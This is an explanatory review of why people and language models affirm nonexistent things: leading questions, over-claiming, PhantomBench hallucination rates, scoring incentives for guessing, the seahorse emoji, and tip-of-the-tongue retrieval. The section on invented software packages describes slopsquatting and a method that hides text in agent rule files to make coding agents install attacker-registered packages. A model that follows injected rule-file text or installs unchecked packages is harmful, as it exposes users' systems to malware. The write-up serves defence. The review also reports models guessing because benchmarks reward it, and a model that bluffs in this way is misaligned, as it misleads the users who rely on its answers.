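The questions differed by only one word, so the effect must come from what that word implies. "The broken headlight" suggests that there was one and leaves open only whether the student noticed it. A student who trusts the questioner has a reason to say yes even without remembering a headlight. The false reports may therefore include guesses as well as false memories, and the same ambiguity arises when a model accepts a name that the user seems to believe in.

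### Claiming to know things that do not exist

People also claim to know invented things without a leading question. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Paulhus, Harms and colleagues asked students to rate their familiarity with 150 people, events, products and ideas from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well). Thirty of the items did not exist, including the physical science terms "cholarine", "ultra-lipid" and "plates of parallax", which appeared alongside real ones such as "nebula" and "photon".

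If any rating above 0 counts as a claim, the students claimed to know 44 per cent of the real items and 25 per cent of the invented ones. Psychologists call claims about real items hits and claims about invented items false alarms. Neither rate is enough to show how much someone knows, because a person who says yes to everything gets every hit. Signal detection theory combines the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F into two measures:

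d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias = [z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.25) is −0.67. The d′ score measures how well a person distinguishes real items from invented ones, and bias measures how readily they say yes in general. The table compares the students' average rates with those of two hypothetical respondents.

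| Respondent | Real items claimed | Invented items claimed | d′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average student | 44% | 25% | 0.52 | −0.41 |
| Readier to say yes (illustration) | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| More knowledgeable (illustration) | 70% | 25% | 1.20 | −0.08 |

Both made-up respondents claim to know 70 per cent of the real items, but only one knows more than the average student, while the other says yes more often.

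Paulhus and colleagues calculated these measures for each student, averaging over several cutoffs on the familiarity scale. Students who distinguished the items well tended to score higher on an IQ test, while those with a high bias tended to score higher on a test of narcissism. In another experiment, students had a lower bias when the instructions warned them that some items did not exist. Bias rose when students tried to make a good impression, even after the warning.

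People over-claim partly to look knowledgeable. We have no reason to assume that models have this motive, but their training may also reward claims of knowledge. The distinction between knowledge and bias applies to models too. A model that rejects every invented name may be good at recognising them, or it may reject most names, including real ones.

### Sixty thousand invented names

Jung and Gonen made PhantomBench's technical terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones. They named events and creative works by combining a phrase found in many real names, such as "Battle for", with a rarer word or phrase.

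This gave them 109,573 candidates. They rejected 31,001 because the exact name appeared in their collection of documents, then removed names that followed overused patterns. The final set has 62,411 names, of which 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law and 25,510 are names of events, works and places.

Two people rated a sample of these names. They found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, but rated the invented events and works less specific, at an average of 2.6 out of 5 compared with 3.6 for rare real ones. A vague name such as "Delta Air train crash" could loosely describe a real incident, so a model that looks for a matching incident has not obviously made a mistake.

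Any specific information about a nonexistent thing is wrong, so the hallucination rate is the share of responses that did not abstain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, classified each response as abstaining or not. On 120 responses, its labels agreed with those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

The definition of abstention is broad enough to include a reply that a term has no particular date of origin, even though that reply presupposes that the term exists. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B had a hallucination rate of only 1 per cent on questions about when invented terms originated, but 14 per cent on questions about whether they existed. A low hallucination rate on questions about dates is therefore weak evidence that a model rejects the name.

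### Direct questions and leading questions

Six widely used open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered questions about all the names. On average, they failed to abstain on 16.2 per cent of questions about whether a thing exists, 22.0 per cent of those about its date, 28.7 per cent about its place, and 33.4 per cent about its meaning. The models' overall rates ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Without Gemma, the average rate still more than doubles, from 10.2 per cent for existence to 22.8 per cent for meaning.

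The table shows results for some of the 23 models Jung and Gonen tested, using 1,060 invented terms and 1,200 invented events, works and places. They tested most of the models on smaller sets of names.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Events and works: does it exist? | Events and works: what is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
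| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 8.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium reasoning) | 2.4% | 41.0% | 3.9% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 14.2% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 9.0% | 30.8% |

GPT-OSS 20B almost never answered that an invented term exists, but it explained the meaning of about two in five invented terms when asked what they meant. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, did about as well as its predecessor when asked directly whether a name exists, and worse when asked what the name means.

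Some newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, accepted almost none of Yu and colleagues' claims about invented entities when asked about them directly and on their own. But those questions invited the models to reject the claim. The table shows that a model can rarely accept invented entities on such questions yet often accept them when the question presupposes the name.

Presupposition cannot explain the whole pattern. "When was X first introduced?" presupposes X at least as strongly as "What does X mean?", but the six models answered it less often. Questions about a term's etymology, uses and related terms also produced more errors than questions about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest that these open questions allow many plausible answers. A model can put together a meaning for "entermolecule chemistry" from the parts of the term, but it cannot get a date from them.

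Loftus and Zanni changed one word, but Jung and Gonen changed the whole question, so Jung and Gonen's results mix the effect of presupposition with the ease of inventing an answer. Researchers could separate the two by comparing "When was X first introduced?" with "Was X ever introduced, and if so, when?", since both call for the same date but only the first presupposes that X was introduced.

Models also accepted invented names somewhat more often if the names closely resembled the real ones they came from, or if a language model rated the wording as more probable. The correlations were only about 0.2, but they fit the pattern of human false memories, in which lures closer to the real items mislead more people.

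### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. In the Qwen3 family, the hallucination rate for questions asking what an invented event or work is fell from 31.0 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters to 9.9 per cent at 14 billion, then rose to 23.5 per cent at 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B also did worse than Llama 3.1 8B on most questions, although the two models come from different releases and may differ in more than size.

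Models that reason at length before answering also had high rates, but the evidence that reasoning causes the errors is weak. Jung and Gonen mostly compared different models, not the same model with and without reasoning. GPT-OSS 20B allows a partial comparison because it has several reasoning levels. Its rate on questions about where a term originated fell from 72.7 per cent at the low level to 43.9 per cent at the medium level. But at the medium level, the model finished only a quarter of its responses to these questions before reaching the length limit. The rate covers only those finished responses, and the others might have had a different rate.

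Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B's rate was 47.2 per cent, against 90.1 per cent for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral 7B did worse than the general Mistral model on medical terms (76.0 against 66.8 per cent), and the legal model SaulLM 7B did much worse than Mistral on legal terms (89.7 against 63.8 per cent). Training on a field's vocabulary may help a model identify terms that are not part of that vocabulary, but it may also help the model write convincing definitions of them.

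### Abstaining on real things

Like the psychologists, Jung and Gonen included real items. They asked eight models about common concepts, which appear at least 500 times in their document collection, and rare ones, which appear at most 15 times. Most models abstained far more often on invented names than on common concepts. But the models that abstained most on invented names, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more on common concepts. Part of their good performance therefore probably comes from a general reluctance to answer, like a low bias on the familiarity questionnaire.

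Models responded to invented names much more like rare concepts than common ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of names, the correlation between abstention on invented and rare concepts was 0.78, compared with 0.31 between invented and common ones. When models abstained, they expressed uncertainty, suggested a different name or asked for context in similar proportions for invented and rare names. With common names, they more often assumed that the thing existed and declined only to give the requested detail.

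Models that abstain often on every kind of question may explain some of the correlation, but not all of it, because they would also raise the correlation with common concepts. The results support the view that models react to how often they have seen a name, not to whether the thing it names exists. This means that if a model avoids accepting invented names just by becoming more cautious about unfamiliar ones, users will have to accept that it also declines many questions about obscure real things.

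### False claims inside an abstention

A response can reject the name and still contain invented details. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Eleven of those 23, or 17 per cent of all 64, included something false or nonexistent. When asked about the "Delta Air train crash", for instance, Qwen3 8B correctly said that no such event seemed to be well documented, then described a plane grounded in Atlanta by a train derailment.

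In other cases, a model replaces the invented name with a real one without saying so. A question about "deathinducing excitation" might get an answer about the death-inducing signaling complex, and the user may not notice the substitution.

Web search often helps. Jung and Gonen observed that the current ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps frequently abstain after a search finds nothing, but they did not measure how often. Search is less useful for rare terms that return only a few poor matches, and some hospitals and government agencies cannot let a model search the web. Searching can also make the problem worse if someone has published articles about the invented thing, as the fabricator did in Yu and colleagues' simulated web.

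### Why guessing can pay

One explanation for why models answer with so little information is how they are trained. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pre-training makes some errors unavoidable and that later training rewards models for guessing.

They compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of recognising one. Suppose we take a mixture of half valid statements and half errors, and classify each one as valid if a base model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that

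err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the base model produces an error and err_class is the share of statements that it misclassifies. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually small after pre-training.

For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the model can classify statements about it no better than chance, so err_class is about 0.5. The formula then gives an error rate close to 1. A related result is that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

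A base model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict ordinary text very badly. Post-training can teach it to say this only when it is uncertain. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than abstaining. On 100 questions where each guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right, a model that always guesses scores about 10 and a model that always abstains scores 0. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

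They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering beats abstaining only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the paper's text gives 2, which does not match its formula). If a model is 60 per cent sure, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 90 per cent, the expected score rises to 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, and the model should answer.

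Some newer tests give credit for abstaining. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) awards up to three points for facts about a real person or thing, one point for an abstention, and none for a response that describes the wrong thing. If an answer earned either three points or none, guessing would have a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence was above one third.

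This account may also explain why leading questions are so effective. A model can earn a point for answering "No" to "Does X exist?", because that is sometimes the correct answer. But a test question about when something was introduced usually concerns something real, so a model earns nothing by disputing it. Training on such tests would teach a model to supply a date even when there is none. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture by Kalai, gives a similar example. When asked what "PGGB" stands for, Claude Sonnet 4 answered "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", an organisation that does not exist.

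### Objections to the incentive account

The mathematics shows that guessing raises a model's expected score on such tests, but it doesn't show how much the tests influence training. Developers can reward a model for abstaining during post-training even if public benchmarks do not. The large differences between models on PhantomBench suggest that developers make different choices about this. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B come from companies that compete on many of the same benchmarks, but Gemma's hallucination rate was ten times as high.

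A simple scoring rule also leaves out much of what matters to users. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that errors vary in seriousness, that models can hedge or ask questions instead of abstaining, and that the best penalty depends on the application. Even with search, a model still gains by guessing when it finds nothing useful.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against the proposed remedy. Moon tested four families of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of post-training each. The models answered short factual questions, and the prompts stated the scoring rule. With a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. With that instruction, however, raising the threshold from 0.5 to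 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

Offering the models a way to abstain changed their behaviour, but changing the stakes had almost no effect. The models misjudged their own knowledge, but that only partly explains this result, because the problem remained when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it. With a stated probability of 70 per cent, for example, a model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models scored 0.04.

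Larger models respond more. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the incentive argument. In its test of four frontier models, as summarised by Moon, the models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstained would have.

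These results do not refute the incentive account, since models trained to guess might well keep guessing despite a new rule in the prompt. But they do show that printing the rule on a test is not enough. Training on the rule may not be straightforward either. Moon trained an OLMo 3 model to answer or abstain according to the threshold, but it did not consistently follow thresholds absent from its training. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but still failed a test Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its choices about which questions to answer often did not match the rule.

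### When the invented name is a software package

A model can introduce a nonexistent entity without a leading question, and act on it, as happens with invented software packages. Programmers download packages of existing code from public registries, mainly PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript. When a user asks for a program, the model may include a command to install a package that nobody has published, even though the user never mentioned it.

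Anyone can register an unused package name, so an attacker can collect the names that models invent, publish malicious code under them, and wait for someone to run an install command that a model suggested. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the Python developer Seth Larson with the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

Joseph Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of invented package names, testing 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. Churilov (2026) reports in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that, on average, 5.2 per cent of the package names from commercial models in their tests did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open models. The 576,000 code samples they collected contained 205,474 different invented names, 81 per cent of which were each invented by only one model.

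Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. In November, Churilov used two methods for each registry to check whether the names existed, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov excluded packages that already existed when the model named them, but still counted a name as invented if someone registered it later.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package | Responses without usable code |
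|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer an outlier, but the best result was no better than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.6 per cent in the earlier study. GPT-5.4-mini again shows why one rate is not enough. It produced no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, so it had the fewest responses with an invented package even though it had the highest share of invented packages among those it named.

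These percentages are much lower than many on PhantomBench, but they aren't directly comparable because Jung and Gonen asked only about invented names, whereas Churilov used ordinary programming requests. Churilov's prompts also date from the earlier study and may have entered the newer models' training data, which could make these rates too low.

An attack is more likely to work if models repeat the same invention. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 605 different invented packages 1,098 times in total. All five models invented the same 104 names, which appeared 2,699 times in total. More than half of these names were one character away from a registered package's name. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of them from tutorials that use informal names, and produced others by extending a naming convention too far. Models' belief in a seahorse emoji has the same two possible explanations.

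Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names as packages. At least one of these packages contained malware, but others may have come from researchers or people trying to block attacks. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages the registries had since removed. A list of the shared names had accidentally been public for six months. Churilov found no sign that this led to more registrations, but the comparison was too small to detect anything except a large increase.

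Churilov tested models that wrote code in a single response, not coding agents. An agent can search for a package before using it, which should prevent some errors, but it can also install the package without a person reading the command. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), the program may fail to build if the package does not exist, and if an attacker has registered it, the attacker's code can run on the agent's system and steal data. Attackers may also encourage the error. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) presents a method that hides text in the files that tell an agent how to work on a project.

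Unlike most things a model might invent, software packages can be checked against a registry that lists nearly all the real ones. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a coding agent that checks every package name in a model's code. If the agent finds an invented name, it has the model try again with a setting that makes the output more varied, and after several failures it switches to another model. A registry check alone would not stop an attacker who had already registered an invented name, because the package would then exist. The agent would also need evidence that the package is safe and does what the model expects.

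## What happens when a model tries to produce an item that does not exist

A coding agent can look up an invented package in a registry before installing it, but a chat model that has just written "yes, there is a seahorse emoji" usually has no list of emoji to check and has to write the emoji next. People are in a similar position when they are sure they know a word but cannot say it.

### Words on the tip of the tongue

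Roger Brown and David McNeill published the first systematic experiment on the tip-of-the-tongue state in 1966. They read dictionary definitions of 49 rare words to 56 students. Students who felt that a word was about to come, but could not produce it, guessed its first letter and number of syllables and wrote down any other words that came to mind. They got the first letter right more than half the time. When the answer was "sampan", a small flat-bottomed Chinese boat, some of the other words were close to it in meaning, such as "junk" and "houseboat", and some only in sound, such as "Saipan" and "sarong".

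The similar-sounding words are the best sign that these students had stored the missing word. Anyone who understands the definition might think of "junk", but nothing in the definition suggests "Saipan".

In 1991 Deborah Burke and colleagues proposed the transmission-deficit account, in which memory stores a word's meaning and sound separately, and the connection between them weakens with age or when the person rarely uses the word. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, the definition activates the meaning, but too little of that activation reaches the sound. Hearing part of the word should then help by adding to the sound's activation. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that the word's first sound is the most effective partial cue, and they adapted this cue for language models.

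Alternatively, a wrong word such as "Saipan" may come to mind first and block the right one. If so, similar-sounding words should make recall harder, but Antje Meyer and Kathryn Bock found in 1992 that such words tended to help.

### When there is no word to find

A tip-of-the-tongue state does not prove that the person has stored the answer. In 1998 the psychologist Bennett Schwartz mixed ordinary general-knowledge questions with questions that had no answer, and people reported tip-of-the-tongue states even for some of the unanswerable ones. One such question would be who won the invented "Battle for Wagner." In 2000 Schwartz and colleagues had people describe their states in more detail. On average, the illusory states felt weaker than the real ones, and recall seemed less imminent. Because these are averages, a person can't conclude from a weak feeling about one word that the word does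 not exist.

Illusory states count against the direct-access account and fit better with the cue-familiarity and accessibility accounts. But they may still involve a real memory. For example, someone trying to name the winner of the Battle for Wagner may be close to recalling a real general from another war.

Partial recall can also be illusory. Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary found in 2023 that people in tip-of-the-tongue states were more likely to report recalling part of a word, such as its first letter, even when that part was wrong. Brown and McNeill's students did much better than chance, so some partial recall is real. But a reported letter is evidence of a stored word only if someone can check it against the answer, and a question about a nonexistent thing has no answer.

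### What people remember about the emoji

Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) describes people who remember a small seahorse emoji with a curled tail, usually facing left. Unicode has never included one, and neither did the early emoji set that SoftBank offered on Japanese phones in 1997.

Someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji, but Unicode rejected it in 2018, according to duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*. Discussion of the proposal may have strengthened the association between seahorses and emoji in training data, even when it correctly reported the rejection.

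*Long time no sea* (2026) reports finding a seahorse symbol in the character set of a 1988 Toshiba word processor. It took the dragon's place as the fifth animal of the zodiac, between the rabbit and the snake. The Japanese word for seahorse literally means "the dragon's lost child". The post jokes that people who remember a seahorse emoji may have used this machine, but that could explain very few of the memories. Unicode still had no seahorse emoji in July 2026.

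### Inside a model searching for the emoji

Theia Vogel's 2025 blog post is the best-known attempt to explain why models print the wrong symbol. In Vogel's tests, models answered that the emoji exists 83 to 100 per cent of the time. Vogel used the logit lens on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to see which tokens its middle layers predicted as it tried to print the emoji.

The text up to that point already includes the claim that a seahorse emoji exists, so an emoji naturally comes next. In the middle layers, the lens showed tokens for "sea" and "horse" along with a fragment that begins many emoji. This suggests that the model was combining the ideas of a seahorse and an emoji. The same process works for a horse because "horse" combined with "emoji" lies close to the pattern for the real horse emoji.

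*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang, who compares the way the model combines "seahorse" and "emoji" to word2vec, an older method for turning words into vectors in which adding two vectors can combine their meanings. No token matches the resulting pattern, so the final scoring step favours the closest existing token, which is a fish emoji in Huang's example. The fish emoji then becomes part of the model's input at the next step, which can set off a series of attempted corrections.

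A small example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that each vector has three numbers, for "sea animal", "horse" and "emoji". The idea of a seahorse is (2, 1, 0) and the idea of an emoji is (0, 0, 2), so their sum is h = (2, 1, 2). To score a token, the model takes the dot product of h and the token's pattern, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

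p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j),

where s_i is the score of token i. Suppose the vocabulary contains only three tokens.

| Token (illustration) | Pattern | Dot product with h | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (2, 0, 2) | 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 | 84% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 2, 2) | 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 | 11% |
| The word "seahorse" | (2, 1, 0) | 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 | 4% |

If the vocabulary contained a seahorse emoji with the pattern (2, 1, 2), it would score 9 and have a probability of 70 per cent. The fish would still score 8, but its probability would be only 26 per cent.

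Subtracting 5 from every score would leave all the probabilities the same, so the fish's high probability in the table shows only that the other tokens match even less well. The formula has no outcome for "nothing matches", so a model can express that only by giving a high score to a token that starts a phrase such as "there isn't one". Such a phrase is less likely once the text has announced the emoji.

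The example also suggests why models print different animals. If the idea of a seahorse were (1, 2, 0), closer to a horse than to a fish, the horse emoji would score 8 and the fish 6. Even with the original numbers, a model that samples from these probabilities would print the horse about one time in nine.

### How far the logit lens supports this explanation

Vogel's analysis is an informal blog post about the internal activations of one model, and the closed models behind ChatGPT and Claude may work differently. The lens can only display tokens in the vocabulary. It cannot display a seahorse emoji, so Vogel had to infer the combination from separate tokens. *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the lens, warns that activations probably contain information that the method does not show.

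Many emoji also take several tokens, which the simple example leaves out. A model may produce a token that many animal emoji share before it produces the one that makes the emoji a fish or a horse. It could therefore be committed to printing some emoji before it has determined which one.

Steering would be a stronger test. If the model combines the two ideas, removing the "sea" part of the vector should make it print a horse emoji more often, and removing the "emoji" part should make it write the word "seahorse".

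The explanation also doesn't account for why the model believed the item existed. It only describes how the model went from saying "yes, there is" to producing the fish.

### How newer models answer

Newer models give different answers about whether a seahorse emoji exists. When Opper, an AI software company, asked a group of them, GPT-5 answered that it does and told users to search for "seahorse" on their emoji keyboards. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, all from early 2026, correctly answered that it does not. Kimi's answer added that one might arrive with Unicode 17.0 in 2025, but none did.

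The answers were worse when Opper asked six models whether they could type the seahorse emoji. Five ended up saying they could, and only Claude Opus 4.6 correctly said that the emoji does not exist. The question presupposes that the emoji exists, so the result fits the pattern for leading questions, though one run of each question is very little evidence.

One reply to the typing question listed the fish, tropical fish, blowfish, shark, whale, dolphin and octopus emoji, found no seahorse among them, and concluded that the answer should be no. Listing the items in a category before answering can therefore reveal that the requested one is missing.

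### Real words that models cannot name

Models also fail to produce words that do exist. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words, many of them rare. One of the six, Qwen2.5-72B, had reworded the definitions so that they would not match a dictionary entry. Each model tried 21 times to produce each word, once by always choosing the most likely token and 20 times by sampling. For 15 to 29 per cent of the English words and 57 to 72 per cent of the Chinese ones, depending on the model, none of the 21 attempts contained an acceptable answer.

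Given a definition of "unilateralism", for example, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times, but it picked "unilateralism" from four options regardless of their order. When Xia and colleagues told it the word begins with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 further attempts. It never produced the word in 20 attempts without a letter hint or in 20 with a wrong first letter.

Most cases were less clear, and 21 failures do not show that a model can never produce a word. A model that produces a word in 10 per cent of attempts has about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of missing it 20 times in a row. Xia and colleagues therefore compared giving the model a cue with a plain retry, which gave it 20 more attempts without help.

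| Condition after 21 failures | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without a cue | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct cue raised production by about 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese. The wrong cue lowered it below the retry rate, so an extra hint alone does not explain the increase.

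The letter cue helped about as much on definitions with only one answer as on the others, so its effect is not explained by it telling the model which of several fitting words the researchers wanted. Three people checked the English definitions, and a majority judged 330 of 640 to have only one answer. The cue raised production by 50.5 points on these and by 50.1 points on the others.

Passing the recognition test is weaker evidence that a model has stored a word. When Xia and colleagues replaced the correct option with a real word that fits the definition less well, models consistently chose the replacement for 28 to 41 per cent of the items, depending on the model and language. Models can evidently pass the test partly by working out which option suits the definition. Failing the test does not reliably show that a model lacks the word either. When given the first letter, the models produced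 49 per cent of the English words that they had been unable to produce or recognise.

### Retrieval or constrained search

Xia and colleagues also gave four models the first letter of a pseudoword, a made-up string that resembles a real word. The models produced the pseudoword in 0 of 1,600 English cases. In Chinese, where the pseudowords were new combinations of existing characters, they produced it in 1 of 1,596 cases.

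This result is less decisive than it looks. So many strings begin with any given letter that even a model that freely made up words would almost never produce the exact one the researchers had chosen. A better test of whether models invent words to fit a cue would be to count how often they make up any nonword at all.

The letter "u" could lead a model to "unilateralism" in two ways. The first is retrieval, in which the model has already linked the definition to the word, and the letter makes that link strong enough for the model to produce the word. The second is constrained search, in which the model searches words beginning with "u" for the one that best fits the definition, much like solving a crossword clue after filling in the first square.

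Both explanations predict that the correct letter will help and that a wrong letter will hurt, because "unilateralism" does not begin with it. Both also predict that the model will not produce pseudowords, because the prompt asks for a real word and neither process would find a word that the model had never stored. The experiment therefore shows that the model knows the word "unilateralism", but not that it had linked the word to this definition before the cue.

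A comparison with decoys, real words that were not the answer, gives some evidence for retrieval. When the decoy fitted the definition about as well as the answer, a constrained search should have found both equally often. Given each word's first letter, the models produced the answer in 62 per cent of cases and the decoy in 33 per cent. But this comparison used only 44 English items, and the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese there was essentially no difference, at 32 and 31 per cent. The answers may also have been more common than the decoys, or have appeared more often near the words in the definition.

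A search should benefit most from letters that begin few words, because these rule out more candidates. The first letter elicited 65 per cent of English words in the third with the fewest competitors and 56 per cent in the third with the most. This difference is in the direction expected from a search. Xia and colleagues treat it as small, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a larger effect.

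### Giving a model the start of its answer

Sok and colleagues tested whether a similar cue helps with facts. They gave trivia and other factual questions to 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They then placed the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's response and let the model continue. For their main results, they used only answers of at least two tokens, so that the cue could not be the whole answer.

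This one token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on the English questions, and 40 to 50 per cent in every model except the three weakest. Larger models made fewer errors, but the token corrected a similar share of them. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, so supplying just any first token was not enough.

Sok and colleagues chose the first token because models are least certain there. They measured this with entropy,

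H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i,

which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. In Llama 3.1 8B, entropy was highest at the first token of the answer and dropped sharply afterwards. First-token entropy also predicted whether the answer would be correct almost as well as the average over the whole answer did. A model thus seems to choose its answer mostly at the first token and then complete what it has started, which may be why a wrong start is so costly.

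The cue also gives away information, sometimes more than a letter does, since a token can be a whole word. In an example from Sok and colleagues, someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without knowing the fact. The researchers therefore looked at errors in which none of the model's likely first tokens could begin the correct answer, and paired questions with the same type of answer. If one answer was Paris and the other London, they tried the start of each name on both questions, so every token was the correct cue for one question and an incorrect cue for the other. They also matched the two starts so that the probabilities the model gave them beforehand were within a factor of about 2.7 of each other.

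| Model | Answer changed by correct cue | Answer changed by incorrect cue | Correct start continued more confidently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 78% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 63% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 89% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 83% | 60% |

The models changed their answers slightly more often after an incorrect cue than after a correct one, so whether a model completes a cue does not indicate whether the cue is correct. Their confidence was somewhat more informative. In the last column, all four models scored above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They seem to have stored something that favours the correct answer over another answer of the same type. Sok and colleagues describe this as recognising a correct start, but the models failed to do so on close to a third of the questions or more.

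The models could rarely use this information to correct themselves. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, Sok and colleagues tried 36 possible first characters and had the model score the results. The correct answer was among the candidates for two thirds of the questions, but the model usually scored its own wrong start higher.

With written reasoning, the models sometimes reached the same answers without a cue. When Llama 3.1 8B made 16 attempts with reasoning, at least one was correct for 77 per cent of the errors that the cue had fixed, compared with 59 per cent of all its errors. For the 70B version, the figures were 62 and 47 per cent. The models could therefore produce many of the answers without a cue, though someone still had to pick the right attempt out of the 16.

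Xia and colleagues got a very different result for facts. In their test, a first-unit cue brought out only 2 per cent of the missing answers, compared with 63 per cent for comparable English words. But their 300 questions covered capitals, chemical elements and 90 multiplication problems. All four models failed on about 100 questions, so the multiplication problems may account for many of the failures. A model has to calculate a product, and knowing the first digit helps little. The result does not contradict Sok and colleagues, whose questions mostly asked for names, places and dates.

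### Stored facts that do not come out

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked how many factual errors come from missing knowledge (empty shelves) and how many from failure to recall stored knowledge (lost keys). They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They wrote ten questions about each fact and tested 13 models.

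To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. In one version the model had to continue the text, and in the other it had to answer a question about what came next. To test recall, they asked four questions without this text, two in each direction, such as where Oasis first played and which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model answered each question eight times, and its score was

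g = (correct answers) / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

They counted a fact as encoded if g was above 0.5 on at least one of the two versions with the Wikipedia text, and as known if g was above 0.5 on all four questions without it.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. The strongest models still failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they answered without reasoning first, and 11 or 12 per cent when they reasoned. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models now miss such facts mainly because they fail to recall them, and much less because they lack the knowledge.

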